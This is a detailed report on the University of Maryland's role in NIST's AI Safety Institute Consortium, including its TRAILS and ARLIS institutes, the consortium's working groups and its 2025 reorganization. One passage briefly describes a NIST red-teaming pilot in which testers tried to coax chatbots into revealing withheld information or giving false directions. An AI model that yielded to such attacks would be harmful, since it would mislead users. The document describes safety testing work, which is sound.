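# The University of Maryland in NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium

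## How the consortium was set up and how Maryland joined

The University of Maryland, College Park, became a founding member of the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) in February 2024. The consortium brought together companies, universities, civil-society groups and a few government bodies to help the United States develop ways to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce, convened the consortium and still runs it. The group has been called the NIST AI Consortium since May 2026. Two parts of the university led its participation. One was the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), and the other was the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS).

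### NIST and the 2023 executive order

Congress founded NIST in 1901 to help American industry. According to NIST's own history, the country's measurement infrastructure was second-rate and lagged behind those of Britain and Germany. NIST describes itself as a non-regulatory agency. It publishes measurements, standards and guidance but does not enforce them. Its main document on AI in 2023 was the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework released that January to help organizations manage the risks of their AI systems.

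On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. Section 4.1 gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days, or until late July 2024, to produce a set of guidelines (Federal Register, 2023). NIST had to write a companion to its risk framework for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) and another to its guidance on secure software development. It had to start work on benchmarks for auditing what AI systems can do, especially where they could cause harm, as in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also had to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose to find its flaws, and help make test environments available.

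Much of this work extended what NIST was already doing, which partly explains why the job went to NIST. But in its call for consortium members, the agency acknowledged that putting the risk framework into practice required improvements in "our ability to evaluate and validate AI systems". This is why it spoke of a new "measurement science" for AI, meaning the study of how to measure a system's abilities, risks and effects reliably enough to compare results from different testers.

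The order was in force throughout the months when Maryland applied and joined. A later order in the notes to the U.S. Code refers to it as revoked.

### The institute and its consortium

Two days after the signing, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST (*At the Direction of President Biden*, 2023). The institute was to evaluate the most advanced AI models, help develop standards for their safety and testing, and give researchers environments in which to study emerging risks. In its call for consortium members the next day, NIST (2023) described the consortium as "a core element" of the institute.

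The AI Safety Institute was a government office headed by Elizabeth Kelly, with Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. The consortium was the group of outside organizations attached to it, and Maryland belonged to the consortium but not to the institute. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, told reporters in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Press Briefing* that the consortium would connect the institute's research and testing with the wider community of people working on AI safety. People confused the institute and the consortium from the start. For example, Crouse (2024), in *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*, described the institute as a joint public and private research group, which fits the consortium much better.

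The institute had little money at the time, which made outside help more valuable. In February 2024, VentureBeat reported in *White House touts new AI safety consortium* that the source of the institute's funding was unclear, and quoted Rumman Chowdhury, a former head of AI ethics at Twitter, who called it "an unfunded mandate". A group of senators had asked in January for $10 million to establish the institute. In March, the Office of Senator Todd Young, in *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), welcomed the year's spending bill for including that sum. NIST said openly that it wanted the "additional resources and capabilities" of consortium members to meet the order's requirements.

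### From letter of interest to agreement

NIST published its call, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), in the Federal Register on November 2, 2023. Any organization that could contribute expertise, products, data or models could apply, starting with a letter of interest submitted through a web form, by email or on paper. The letter had to name a contact and describe the role the organization would play, the expertise it would bring, and the products, services, data or other technical capabilities it would use. NIST told applicants to leave out proprietary information, because it would not treat anything in the letters as proprietary. It also planned a workshop for November 17 for organizations that wanted to learn more before committing.

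NIST expected members to contribute from this list:

- technical expertise in at least one of seventeen fields, among them AI metrology (another name for measurement science), red-teaming, fairness, human-AI teaming, psychometrics and economic analysis;
- models, data or products that could help show how to make AI systems safe and trustworthy under the risk framework;
- infrastructure for consortium projects;
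- meeting space, and the hosting of visiting researchers, workshops and conferences.

An applicant did not need to offer every type of contribution. In NIST's news release, Jacob Taylor, a senior advisor at the agency, referred to "combinations of expertise, products, data and models". A university with people and space to offer but no commercial AI model could therefore qualify. Maryland did not say in either of its announcements what it had offered in its letter.

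The call also listed nine tasks for the consortium. Several, including benchmarks for harmful capabilities, red-teaming guidance and test environments, closely repeat the executive order. Others go beyond section 4.1 of the order, such as criteria for the skills AI workers need and research into how people make sense of AI in different settings. NIST later divided the members among five working groups.

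NIST's documents differ on the closing date for letters. In its news release, NIST asked for them by December 2, 2023, but in the formal notice published the same day as the release, it said it would accept them "on an ongoing basis" and begin joint work no earlier than December 4. In its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), the agency later counted more than 600 letters received by January 15, 2024.

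Roughly a third of those applicants were members when the consortium was announced. Under the published rules, selection was not a great honor, because NIST had said it would accept participants who sent complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis, and it set out no scheme for ranking them. Being left off the first list was not a rejection either, since earlier applicants stayed eligible. A year after the executive order, the U.S. Department of Commerce put the membership at about 280. Maryland's place on the first list is good evidence that the university applied in time with something relevant to offer, but it does little to show that NIST rated Maryland above the universities that were missing.

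Finally, each organization that NIST selected had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with the agency. NIST could use a different agreement for organizations that the law bars from signing CRADAs. Maryland signed a CRADA.

### What the agreement allowed

A CRADA lets a federal laboratory do research jointly with an outside partner. It is neither a purchase nor a grant. Its legal basis dates from 1986 and is now in section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. Under that section, both sides may provide personnel, services, facilities, equipment, intellectual property and other resources. The partner may also provide money, but the definition bars the government from providing "funds to non-Federal parties". Another clause likewise lets a laboratory accept and use a partner's funds, staff, services and property, but provide only staff, services and property in return.

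The University of Maryland Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS), the home of TRAILS, published the longer of the university's two announcements, *UMD Joins National Consortium Dedicated to Improving AI Trustworthiness and Safety* (2024), on February 9, 2024. It said the CRADA allowed a "seamless transfer of funding", personnel, services, equipment, intellectual property and other resources between the university and the federal government. That description is fair for personnel, services, equipment and intellectual property, but it is wrong about funding if it means that NIST could pay Maryland under the agreement. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009) states that the agency "cannot provide funds" to its collaborators.

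The mistake was probably innocent. The statute says the outside partner may contribute funds, personnel, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, and UMIACS listed them in nearly the same order. It seems to have applied the partner's list to both sides. NIST could still fund Maryland outside the consortium, and had already done so through TRAILS, which began in 2023 with a $20 million grant from the National Science Foundation and NIST.

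The only reported payment for consortium membership is a $1,000 annual fee that selected members had to pay, according to a VentureBeat article that draws on NIST's web pages. The statute permits such a fee because it allows a laboratory to accept money from a partner. NIST no longer mentions a fee in its FAQ, as updated in June 2025, and Maryland did not mention one in either announcement, so it is unclear whether the university ever paid.

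The law also sets the main rules on inventions and secrets, while the consortium's own contract covers the details. A partner may keep title to anything its employees invent on their own, and normally gives the government a free license to use it. For an invention made by the laboratory's staff, the partner gets an option on an exclusive license in an agreed field. In a consortium, the partners divide those rights among themselves. The laboratory must not disclose a partner's trade secrets, and it may withhold commercially sensitive results of the joint work for up to five years. Withholding results would be somewhat at odds with NIST's promise in the call that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent".

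### The announcement of February 8, 2024

Raimondo presented the consortium at a press conference in Washington. In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*, the U.S. Department of Commerce called its more than 200 members the largest collection of test and evaluation teams so far. This claim was about the consortium's membership, and the members had barely begun their joint work.

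NIST's inaugural member list includes "University of Maryland, College Park." It also includes OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, along with banks, hospitals, the New York Public Library and the tractor maker Deere. Many other universities are listed, including Carnegie Mellon, Princeton, Johns Hopkins and Stanford. Some universities joined through a single center, as Purdue did through its Governance and Responsible AI Lab, but Maryland's entry covers the whole campus. Maryland was not among the five members NIST marked as provisional, a term NIST did not explain on the list. Of the three universities that run TRAILS with Maryland, Cornell has its own entry, but George Washington and Morgan State do not.

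Maryland announced its membership the same day through its press office. The UMD Right Now (2024) release has the same title as the UMIACS version but is shorter and lacks the sentence about the CRADA. Both versions include a statement from Gregory Ball, the university's vice president for research. In its most specific part, Ball expected membership to let the university work closely with the federal government and others in carrying out and expanding "priority projects involving research, testing and guidance on AI safety". The rest, on AI tools "growing at an unprecedented pace" and on benefits and risks that need closer examination, follows the wording of NIST's November call almost phrase for phrase, so it gives little indication of what Maryland itself had in mind.

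Statements from the two lead institutes were only slightly more specific. Hal Daumé III, the computer scientist who leads TRAILS, expected its mission of bringing ethics, human rights and a wider range of people into AI development to "align well" with the consortium's activities. Craig Lawrence, then interim executive director of ARLIS, hoped the laboratory could help coordinate policy and methods for AI engineering and assurance across the federal government. The university also named several other centers with an interest in AI, from industrial applications to brain imaging, but assigned none of them a task in the consortium. It gave the number of its AI researchers as "more than 200" in one version of the announcement and "almost 200" in the other. Neither version includes a project, a budget or a date for results.

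Membership gave the university no authority over AI developers. The executive order came closest to compulsion in section 4.2, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to require the makers of certain powerful models to report on their safety tests, including the results of red-teaming based on NIST's guidance. Consortium members could hope to influence that guidance, but the power to demand reports belonged to the Secretary, and the guidance bound nobody else.

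Membership did not imply NIST's endorsement. NIST stated this most clearly in the wording it prescribed for members under the revised agreement of 2026. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the agency does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium and "does not endorse any product or service used". In the original call, NIST had already told applicants that it could not guarantee that it would use every submission, or that the products they proposed would be included in the consortium's work.

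## Maryland's two lead institutes and their ties to NIST

The two institutes that led Maryland's participation do very different work. TRAILS is an academic institute that studies when people should trust AI and tries to give the public a say in how developers build it. ARLIS does research for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Maryland's announcements do not explain why it paired them, but the range of NIST's work suggests a reason. In a December 2023 request for information about its duties under the executive order, NIST (2023) asked for advice on cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, gender-based violence, accessibility and human rights. With ARLIS's expertise in national security and TRAILS's in public participation, the two institutes could cover more of that range than either could alone.

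Neither institute said how they would divide the work. UMIACS expected TRAILS to play "a significant role" and described ARLIS in one sentence. ARLIS put its own name first in its headline and stressed its expertise in national security.

### What TRAILS does

The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced TRAILS on May 4, 2023, as one of seven new AI institutes that would share $140 million. TRAILS researchers come from Maryland, George Washington, Morgan State and Cornell. According to UMD Right Now's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023), the aim was to change AI from a field driven mainly by technological innovation to one driven by ethics, human rights and the views of communities that developers had ignored.

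TRAILS wants people's trust in an AI system to match how trustworthy the system is. Daumé, its director, warned that people often "overtrust" AI systems, relying on them for things they cannot do, but can also "undertrust" systems that would help them. In George Washington University's *GW to Co-Lead New $20 million NSF Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2023), David Broniatowski, who leads that university's part of the work, gave the example of a system that may learn the biases of the people who designed it or labeled its data, while its users take its output to be objective.

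TRAILS organized its research along four lines:

- Katie Shilton of Maryland leads work on participatory design, which involves the people an AI system affects in developing it.
- Tom Goldstein, also of Maryland, leads work on machine-learning methods, including tools that make systems more robust and easier to understand.
- Broniatowski leads research on how people make sense of AI systems.
- Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington leads research on governance. Aaronson's view is that there is "no trust without participation and no accountability without participation."

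Morgan State leads community projects on AI and education, and Valerie Reyna of Cornell contributes research on human judgment.

Broniatowski uses experiments and psychometrics (the measurement of mental traits and abilities) to test whether an explanation of an AI system's output helps people understand it. This research fits the consortium especially well because NIST had listed both psychometrics and human-AI teaming among the fields of expertise it wanted from members.

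### How TRAILS is tied to NIST

The clearest link is funding, although NIST's share is not public. The university's launch announcement attributed the whole $20 million to NSF and mentioned NIST only as a source of further support. On the same day, however, NIST (2023) said a partnership between the two agencies funded TRAILS, and the university's later announcements credit both. HigherGov's copy of the federal award record, *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, also names NIST as a funding partner but gives no amount. The award runs from June 1, 2023, to May 31, 2028. The government initially committed $2.25 million, and the total had reached $17.19 million by September 2025.

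The award is a cooperative agreement, so the funding agency is more involved than it would be with an ordinary grant. It is separate from the consortium's similarly named CRADA and, unlike the CRADA, allows the government to pay the university.

NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, explained the agency's support for TRAILS by saying that the ability to measure how trustworthy AI systems are, and how they affect people, was still limited. She said TRAILS could "help advance our understanding of the foundations of trustworthy AI." NIST gave much the same reason six months later when it called for consortium members, so its support for TRAILS fits its wider interest in measurement science. Locascio had been the university's vice president for research before moving to NIST in 2022. Nothing in the award record suggests that this connection decided the award, since NSF judged the proposal by its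 own review criteria.

Joint research is harder to find. At the launch, UMD Right Now said NIST officials would work with TRAILS on measures, benchmarks, test beds and certification methods for properties such as safety, fairness and privacy, but it named no project or NIST researcher. In quantum physics, the university and NIST set up the Joint Quantum Institute in 2006, where NIST physicists work alongside Maryland's on the College Park campus. The launch announcements describe no similar arrangement for TRAILS.

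NIST's campus in Gaithersburg is about 20 miles from College Park. UMIACS called TRAILS's location "advantageous", citing Maryland's and George Washington's strong connections with policymakers, agencies and federal laboratories around the capital. Being close makes it easier to meet, and TRAILS and NIST later hosted a consortium meeting together. But the advantage is the university's own assessment. UMIACS gave no example of research that had come from being nearby, and NIST admitted universities as far away as Stanford.

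### What TRAILS told NIST

TRAILS advised NIST shortly before the consortium's launch. NIST published a request for information on December 21, 2023, with responses due by February 2, 2024, and limited to 25 pages. The request covered three of NIST's assignments: guidelines for AI safety and security, ways to reduce the risks of synthetic content, and a plan for promoting technical standards abroad. NIST said it was especially interested in "specific and actionable" information.

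Several of the questions suited TRAILS. NIST asked how to gather feedback from people in a structured way, including through randomized trials. It also asked what mix of backgrounds and skills a red team should have, how AI affects the performance of teams of people and machines, and how to include a wider range of people in writing standards.

NIST's list of comments received includes a reply from TRAILS dated February 2. The list has about 240 entries, from AI companies and advocacy groups to anonymous individuals. ARLIS is not on it. UMIACS said the TRAILS faculty had focused on "socio-technical solutions", which deal with the people and institutions around an AI system as well as the system itself. UMIACS mentioned values-centered design, participatory approaches and trustworthy collaboration between people and AI, but no individual recommendations.

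The reply shows that TRAILS was taking part in NIST's work under the executive order six days before the consortium's public launch. It does not show that TRAILS had special access, because anyone could respond, and a place on the list does not show whether NIST took the advice.

### ARLIS and AI assurance

ARLIS is a university-affiliated research center, one of more than a dozen that the Defense Department maintains for long-term access to particular research and engineering skills. The department can give a center work in its specialty without holding an open competition for each contract, and it expects the center to stay free of conflicts of interest. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory is a well-known example. ARLIS specializes in intelligence and security, and its work on AI includes research, policy, academic outreach and workforce training.

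Craig Lawrence, the interim executive director, said that ARLIS had "already made significant contributions to AI engineering and AI assurance" for the defense and intelligence agencies. AI engineering means building AI systems that work reliably outside the laboratory. AI assurance means gathering evidence that a system will do what its users need and finding out where it will fail. For instance, a team might test an image-recognition system on blurred or deliberately altered pictures, then tell its users when not to rely on it. Some of ARLIS's work may be secret, but it did not name any systems it had tested or methods it had developed, so outsiders have little besides Lawrence's statement by which to judge its contributions.

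Lawrence offered the consortium this experience and a "whole of government perspective". The red-teaming guidelines that the executive order required from NIST did not cover AI used as a component of a national security system, so the coordination between agencies that Lawrence hoped for would fill a gap. ARLIS already worked for agencies that use such systems, so it was well placed to share methods between the military and civilian sides of government. Unlike TRAILS, ARLIS did not mention earlier funding from NIST or work with the agency.

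The two institutes also start from different ideas of safety. Daumé called safety and trustworthiness "inextricably interwoven", particularly for communities that have had no say in many of today's AI systems. On this view, testers have to ask the people who might be harmed what counts as harm. Assurance usually starts instead with the organization that will use the system and needs to know whether it will work.

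These ideas can conflict. For example, an intelligence agency's AI system for translating intercepted messages could pass every test that matters to the agency's analysts, even though the people whose messages it translates never had a say in its use. TRAILS would have reason to object, but testing the translations would not reveal the problem. In other cases the institutes would share a concern. An analyst who relies on a bad translation is overtrusting the system in Daumé's sense, and the agency also has an assurance problem. ARLIS also described its work as "sociotechnical", so the difference is not simply that TRAILS studies people and ARLIS studies machines.

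### TRAILS since 2025

The federal award continued after the AI Safety Institute's reorganization in 2025. Ventsias (2026), writing for the university in August 2026, still credited NSF and NIST with the full $20 million. If that total has not changed, the government had less than $3 million left to commit after September 2025.

TRAILS has also continued to award seed grants, which are small sums meant to get a project far enough to attract outside money. It gave $1.5 million to eight projects in January 2024. Maryland Today's *New AI Seed Grants Support Trustworthy Tech* reports that five more received $685,000 later that year, and its *$750K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-Led Coalition on Trustworthy AI* reports that seven projects shared over $750,000 in 2025. Five projects shared just over $515,000 in August 2026. The average grant has fallen from nearly $190,000 to a little over $100,000.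 One 2024 grant, for AI tools that help teachers, led to a series of other grants, culminating in $4.5 million from the Gates and Walton Family foundations.

Some recent projects are close to the consortium's subjects. In 2025, a Maryland team planned competitions where the public would look for flaws in AI systems, to learn how taking part affects participants' trust. Researchers at George Washington and Maryland were developing an open-source framework for people and organizations to audit language models for their own purposes. In one of the 2026 projects, researchers will study how local governments in Maryland and Washington turn broad AI principles into everyday practice.

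However, the announcements of the last three rounds do not name NIST as a partner in any project. They probably would have named NIST if it had been a partner, since they list a Federal Highway Administration laboratory in a 2024 project on autonomous vehicles. The closest connection is another 2024 project, which planned to use NIST's protocols for trustworthy AI in a toolkit for students and faculty building chatbots. This does not amount to joint research, since anyone can use NIST's published guidance.

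TRAILS has changed how it describes its mission. In early instructions, it told seed-grant applicants that reviewers would consider whether a proposal promoted "participation of underrepresented groups". By 2025, Maryland Today was describing the institute's goal as AI that encourages "tech innovation and competitiveness" through science focused on human rights and human flourishing. The institute's undated *Research* page refers to opportunities for "all Americans" to shape AI and benefit from it.

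The change goes beyond tone, since TRAILS said in 2023 that innovation drove AI too much and by 2025 described it as something to encourage. NIST also removed wording on fairness and safety from the consortium's agreement in 2025, but TRAILS gave no reason for its own changes, and the timing alone cannot show that one led to the other. The research seems to have changed less. The same four people still lead the four lines of work, and public participation is still central to them.

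TRAILS lists NIST among its government partners and says it has provided "expertise and strategic guidance" through such partnerships. Its research page still says that NIST officials "will collaborate" with the institute on measures, benchmarks, test beds and certification methods, a sentence that dates from the launch in May 2023. The sentence may be out of date, but the page does not name anything that TRAILS and NIST have built together.

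## What Maryland and other universities did in the working groups

In 2024, consortium members did their joint work in five working groups. Maryland did not say in either of its announcements which groups its researchers would join, and no Maryland contribution to any group's results is known. The university's best-documented contribution is the consortium's first in-person meeting, which TRAILS hosted there in December 2024.

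### The five groups

At a workshop before the launch, NIST staff proposed four groups: generative AI, synthetic content, the evaluation of AI capabilities, and society and technology (Tabassi and Taylor's slides, *A USAISI Workshop*). By June 2024, *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024) listed five. Red-teaming, originally a topic under evaluations, now had its own group, as did safety and security, and the society and technology group was gone. Judging by its name, that group would have suited TRAILS best, although NIST had planned for it to cover standards and putting the risk framework into practice.

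Tabassi said the groups would "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of the executive order, so the order's assignments to NIST are a good guide to what each group was supposed to help produce:

- The group on risk management for generative AI matched NIST's assignment to write a companion to its risk framework, known as the generative AI profile.
- The group on synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI has made or altered, matched a report and later guidance on how to authenticate, label and detect such content. NIST also included ways to stop AI from producing child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people without their consent.
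- The group on capability evaluations matched the work on benchmarks and test environments.
- The red-teaming group matched the guidelines for red-teaming, or attacking a system on purpose.
- The group on safety and security came closest to the companion guidance on secure software development, but its name suggests a wider subject.

In the red-teaming part of a pilot test that NIST (2025) described, testers tried to make chatbots reveal the endings of television series, suggest recipes with ingredients the user could not eat, or confidently give false travel directions. The television endings stood in for information that a chatbot should not reveal, such as private or dangerous material. NIST also ran the chatbots through a fixed set of prompts and had other people use them normally, because a system can do well in ordinary use and still fail under attack.

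An organization could join as many groups as it could staff. LF AI & Data, a part of the Linux Foundation that supports open-source AI, had members in all five, according to White, Malaika and colleagues.

### How members could influence NIST's guidance

NIST planned for the groups to hold discussions, do joint research, and evaluate test systems and prototypes. It hoped this work would produce guidelines, benchmarks, tools and test environments. In the workshop slides, Taylor compared the consortium with older NIST consortia such as Genome in a Bottle, which supplies carefully characterized human genomes as benchmarks. A laboratory can sequence one of these genomes and check its result against the reference, but AI testers had no equally settled reference.

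The executive order left little time for such work before the first documents were due. NIST released drafts of the generative AI profile and the synthetic-content report in April 2024, less than twelve weeks after it announced the consortium's members. NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content* set a June 2 deadline for public comments, and the final profile was due by July 26.

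Both documents also drew on the Generative AI Public Working Group, which NIST started in June 2023. The profile's text, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, credits public feedback and consultations through that group. Consortium members may well have influenced the revisions, but their contribution to the profile is hard to separate from everyone else's.

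Members could also submit public comments like anyone else. For example, the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group and consortium member, sent NIST comments on the draft profile on the last day of the comment period. In its letter, SIIA (2024) also commented on NIST's plan for promoting AI standards abroad.

Working inside NIST was a more direct route. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, is the generative AI profile. NIST lists eight authors and identifies none of them as a Maryland researcher, but one is Patrick Hall, whom *Reality Check*, by Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), places at George Washington University. That university helps run TRAILS, but neither publication connects Hall with TRAILS, and Tabassi's slides list him as an associate on a NIST team. His authorship is therefore not enough to count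 the profile as partly TRAILS's work.

### The reporting template and other results

The most concrete result that NIST has described is a voluntary reporting template for the generative AI profile (NIST AI 600-1). The profile lists suggested actions for managing the risks of generative AI. Because it is voluntary, a company could say that it follows the profile without explaining what it has done. Organizations using the template would all report the same information, so others could compare their answers.

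The public working group behind the profile concentrated on four subjects: governance, content provenance (where content came from and how it has changed), testing before release, and incident disclosure. Suppose a bank wants to release a chatbot for its customers. Following the profile's advice on testing, its staff would ask the chatbot realistic questions and look for wrong or harmful answers. The bank might then report what it tested, who did the testing, how often the chatbot gave wrong information about an account, and what it changed as a result. It could also report who has the authority to withdraw the chatbot, how customers can tell that AI wrote an answer, and how the bank will disclose serious failures.

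This example is hypothetical, since NIST described the template's purpose but not its questions. If one bank uses fifty easy test questions and another uses five thousand hard ones, their error rates are not comparable, even if both fill in the template honestly. With any such template, organizations would also need to run similar tests, which is why the evaluation and red-teaming groups mattered to the risk management group's work.

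Members presented findings on the template at the December 2024 meeting, along with two other pieces of work, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*.

One was about how to evaluate whether people could misuse foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many purposes) to cause chemical or biological harm. The members' findings covered capability assessment, threat modeling and evaluation methods. In general, a tester has to find out what a model can do, work out who might misuse it and how, and design a test that helps measure that danger. A model that answers textbook biology questions correctly may not help an attacker much, because the attacker may lack materials or laboratory skills rather than facts. NIST did not include the findings themselves in its account of the meeting. In July 2026, NIST said it was restarting the consortium's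 earlier group on chemical and biological security, so members had apparently worked in at least one group more specialized than the five.

In the other piece of work, members assessed the difficulties with safeguards against deliberate misuse and the next steps for improving them, especially for models that companies offer as a service. Users of these models send requests to the company's computers and never get a copy of the model, so the company can screen requests, block some answers and close the accounts of people who abuse the system. NIST did not say which safeguards members examined or how well any of them worked.

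NIST did not name the people or organizations behind any of the three presentations, so Maryland researchers may have contributed to all, some or none of them.

### The December 2024 meeting

Members had met only online until December 2024, when, according to NIST, the consortium held its first in-person meeting at the University of Maryland. It had more than 290 members at the time. GW Engineering's *GW TAI Hosts Reception for U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium* (2025) says TRAILS hosted the meeting, though NIST did not mention TRAILS.

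The meeting's date is uncertain. NIST gave it as December 7, a Saturday, but Werner (2024), in *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST's AI Safety Institute*, gave it as Tuesday, December 3. BABL AI, an auditing company whose consultant took part, published Werner's account on December 9. NIST's page is dated December 12 and refers to "this week's event", which fits neither date. December 3 is more likely because professional meetings are more often held on working days and the date comes from a participant's employer. A dated program from Maryland or TRAILS would be better evidence than either account.

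The meeting was only for members, who could attend in person or online. They reviewed the year's work with NIST staff and discussed priorities for 2025. Blili-Hamelin, the BABL AI consultant, praised the consortium for giving outside organizations "a persistent space" to work together on the science of AI evaluation and safety. This praise comes from a participant in a company announcement, but it suggests that some members valued the regular contact as well as the documents.

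George Washington University's Trustworthy AI initiative held a reception the evening before, where students presented their research to consortium members and could meet people from industry and government. One project was about how companion robots could join the people caring for children with autism, and another tested an AI mentor for university courses. GW Engineering did not describe the students' projects as consortium work. Zoe Szajnfarber, the initiative's faculty director, said many attendees had joined the consortium because they saw the importance of working together on "early governance structures" for AI.

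Hosting the meeting was the kind of contribution NIST had asked for, since its original call listed meeting space and the hosting of workshops and conferences. It also put TRAILS in contact with a large part of the field. But hosting does not show that Maryland helped write the template or test a model, and NIST's account names no Maryland speaker.

### What other universities offered

Other universities' membership announcements also contained more promises than results. The University at Albany's was one of the more specific. *UAlbany Partners on New U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (Nolan, 2024) listed four areas in which its researchers would help, including benchmarks for harmful capabilities and environments for testing AI. The list follows NIST's description of the consortium's tasks almost word for word, so it gives little information about Albany's plans.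 The university's offer to help with red-teaming was more informative. Albany had run a Center for Advanced Red Teaming since 2019, with exercises on four continents, and the center's director, Brandon Behlendorf, hoped to help make the process "rigorous, scientific and consistent". Albany also offered the use of its supercomputers.

Johns Hopkins put its Institute for Assured Autonomy in charge of its consortium work. The institute, which the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) runs jointly with the university's engineering school, studies how to make autonomous systems perform safely even in unpredictable conditions. APL promised expertise in AI assurance and risk management, much as ARLIS did for Maryland. Its staff expected the laboratory to help guide policy but did not name a working group or a planned product.

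The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign joined as a provisional member through its Information and Intelligence Group. According to Newswise, the group's leader, Lav Varshney, called it "a perfect fit" for the consortium and looked forward to contributing to public policy. UNC Charlotte named no researcher, project or working group. Much of its announcement describes the consortium in the same words as Illinois's, which suggests that both universities used text supplied to new members.

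The University of South Dakota gave the clearest account of which working groups its researcher would join. *USD Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* says that KC Santosh, the head of the computer science department, would join four of the five groups, those on risk management, synthetic content, red-teaming, and safety and security. Santosh said the university would use its AI models, risk assessment tools and algorithms. This is more than Maryland disclosed, but it describes only what was planned, and Santosh may have had limited time for each group.

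Some of Carnegie Mellon's work is publicly documented. The university organized a conference in support of NIST's red-teaming guidelines, and the computer scientist Hoda Heidari was one of the organizers. Heidari said there were significant questions about how best to use red-teaming. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Supports NIST Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI*, the vice president for research, Theresa Mayer, said the university often worked with NIST on AI. Because that relationship extends beyond the consortium, the conference is better evidence that Carnegie Mellon helped NIST than that it worked in the red-teaming group.

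The lack of named contributions is better evidence of what NIST and the universities published than of how hard their researchers worked. NIST's rules of July 2026 require each organization's agreement to name everyone who takes part, including people who help only informally. If NIST applied a similar rule in 2024, it has a list of Maryland's participants that is not public.

### What NIST made public

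In May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the work of the consortium as a whole had been unclear since its creation, because NIST had not publicly shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments.

Taken literally, this claim is too strong. NIST had published the consortium's broad goals in its original call, and its account of the December 2024 meeting named the five subjects and the three presentations. But FedScoop was right that outsiders could not follow the work. The account did not include minutes, a list of speakers, the presentations themselves, the template or any description of what the groups had changed in NIST's guidance.

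Some secrecy would have been reasonable. Detailed findings about chemical and biological misuse could help people who intend harm, and companies may be unwilling to discuss weaknesses in their safeguards if competitors will read about them. But NIST had promised openness, and it could still have published an agenda or named the universities in each group. The title of its article on the December meeting refers to research priorities for 2025, but the article does not list any.

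## The consortium after the 2025 reorganization

Donald Trump returned to office about six weeks after consortium members met at the University of Maryland. On January 23, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and the Biden administration's approach to AI ended. The consortium also lost the officials who had set it up. Locascio left NIST at the start of the year to head the American National Standards Institute, and Kelly announced her departure from the AI Safety Institute in early February. Later that month, Fortune (2025) reported that neither NIST nor the institute had a permanent leader.

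The consortium survived, and Maryland is still a member. NIST has since changed the members' agreement twice and given the consortium a new name and new subjects. Those subjects seem to suit ARLIS at least as well as the old ones did, while some of TRAILS's interests have become less prominent. NIST has also restricted what members can say in public, so it is harder to learn what either institute does in the consortium.

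### The March 2025 agreement

In early March 2025, NIST sent members a revised CRADA. According to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, NIST used the agreement to tell scientists who worked with the institute to remove "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. Wired reported a narrower change, in which NIST dropped the three terms from the skills it sought.

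If Wired's account was right, a TRAILS researcher could go on studying fairness, but NIST would no longer be asking for that expertise. If Biometric Update's was right, the researcher would have to describe the work differently or keep it out of the consortium. NIST's later documents show at least that NIST changed the skills it asked for. Its 2023 call listed seventeen fields of expertise, including fairness, red-teaming and human-AI teaming. The application page that NIST updated in October 2026 lists eleven fields and omits those three. It does include governance, explainability and psychometrics, so TRAILS still has plenty to offer.

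The earlier agreement had strongly encouraged members to look for discriminatory behavior in AI models, such as bias by race, gender or age. Trump's order aimed instead to rid AI of "ideological bias". In April, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that this directive had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners.

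Some people in the technology industry welcomed the new policy as protection against politically motivated limits on research. Others were alarmed, partly because NIST was reportedly preparing to lay off 497 employees. Jason Corso, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, compared the administration's approach to a Trojan horse, with American leadership in AI on the outside and "the dismantling of federal responsibility" inside.

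The agreement no longer includes the word "fairness," but the measurement problem remains. Testing whether a model ranks equally qualified job applicants differently by race is as technical as testing how often it gets facts wrong. But a researcher who wants to run a fairness test with other members now has less text in the agreement to cite in support.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

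On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI stayed within NIST and was to be the AI industry's main government contact for testing. It would evaluate models for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, examine foreign adversaries' systems for back doors, and represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

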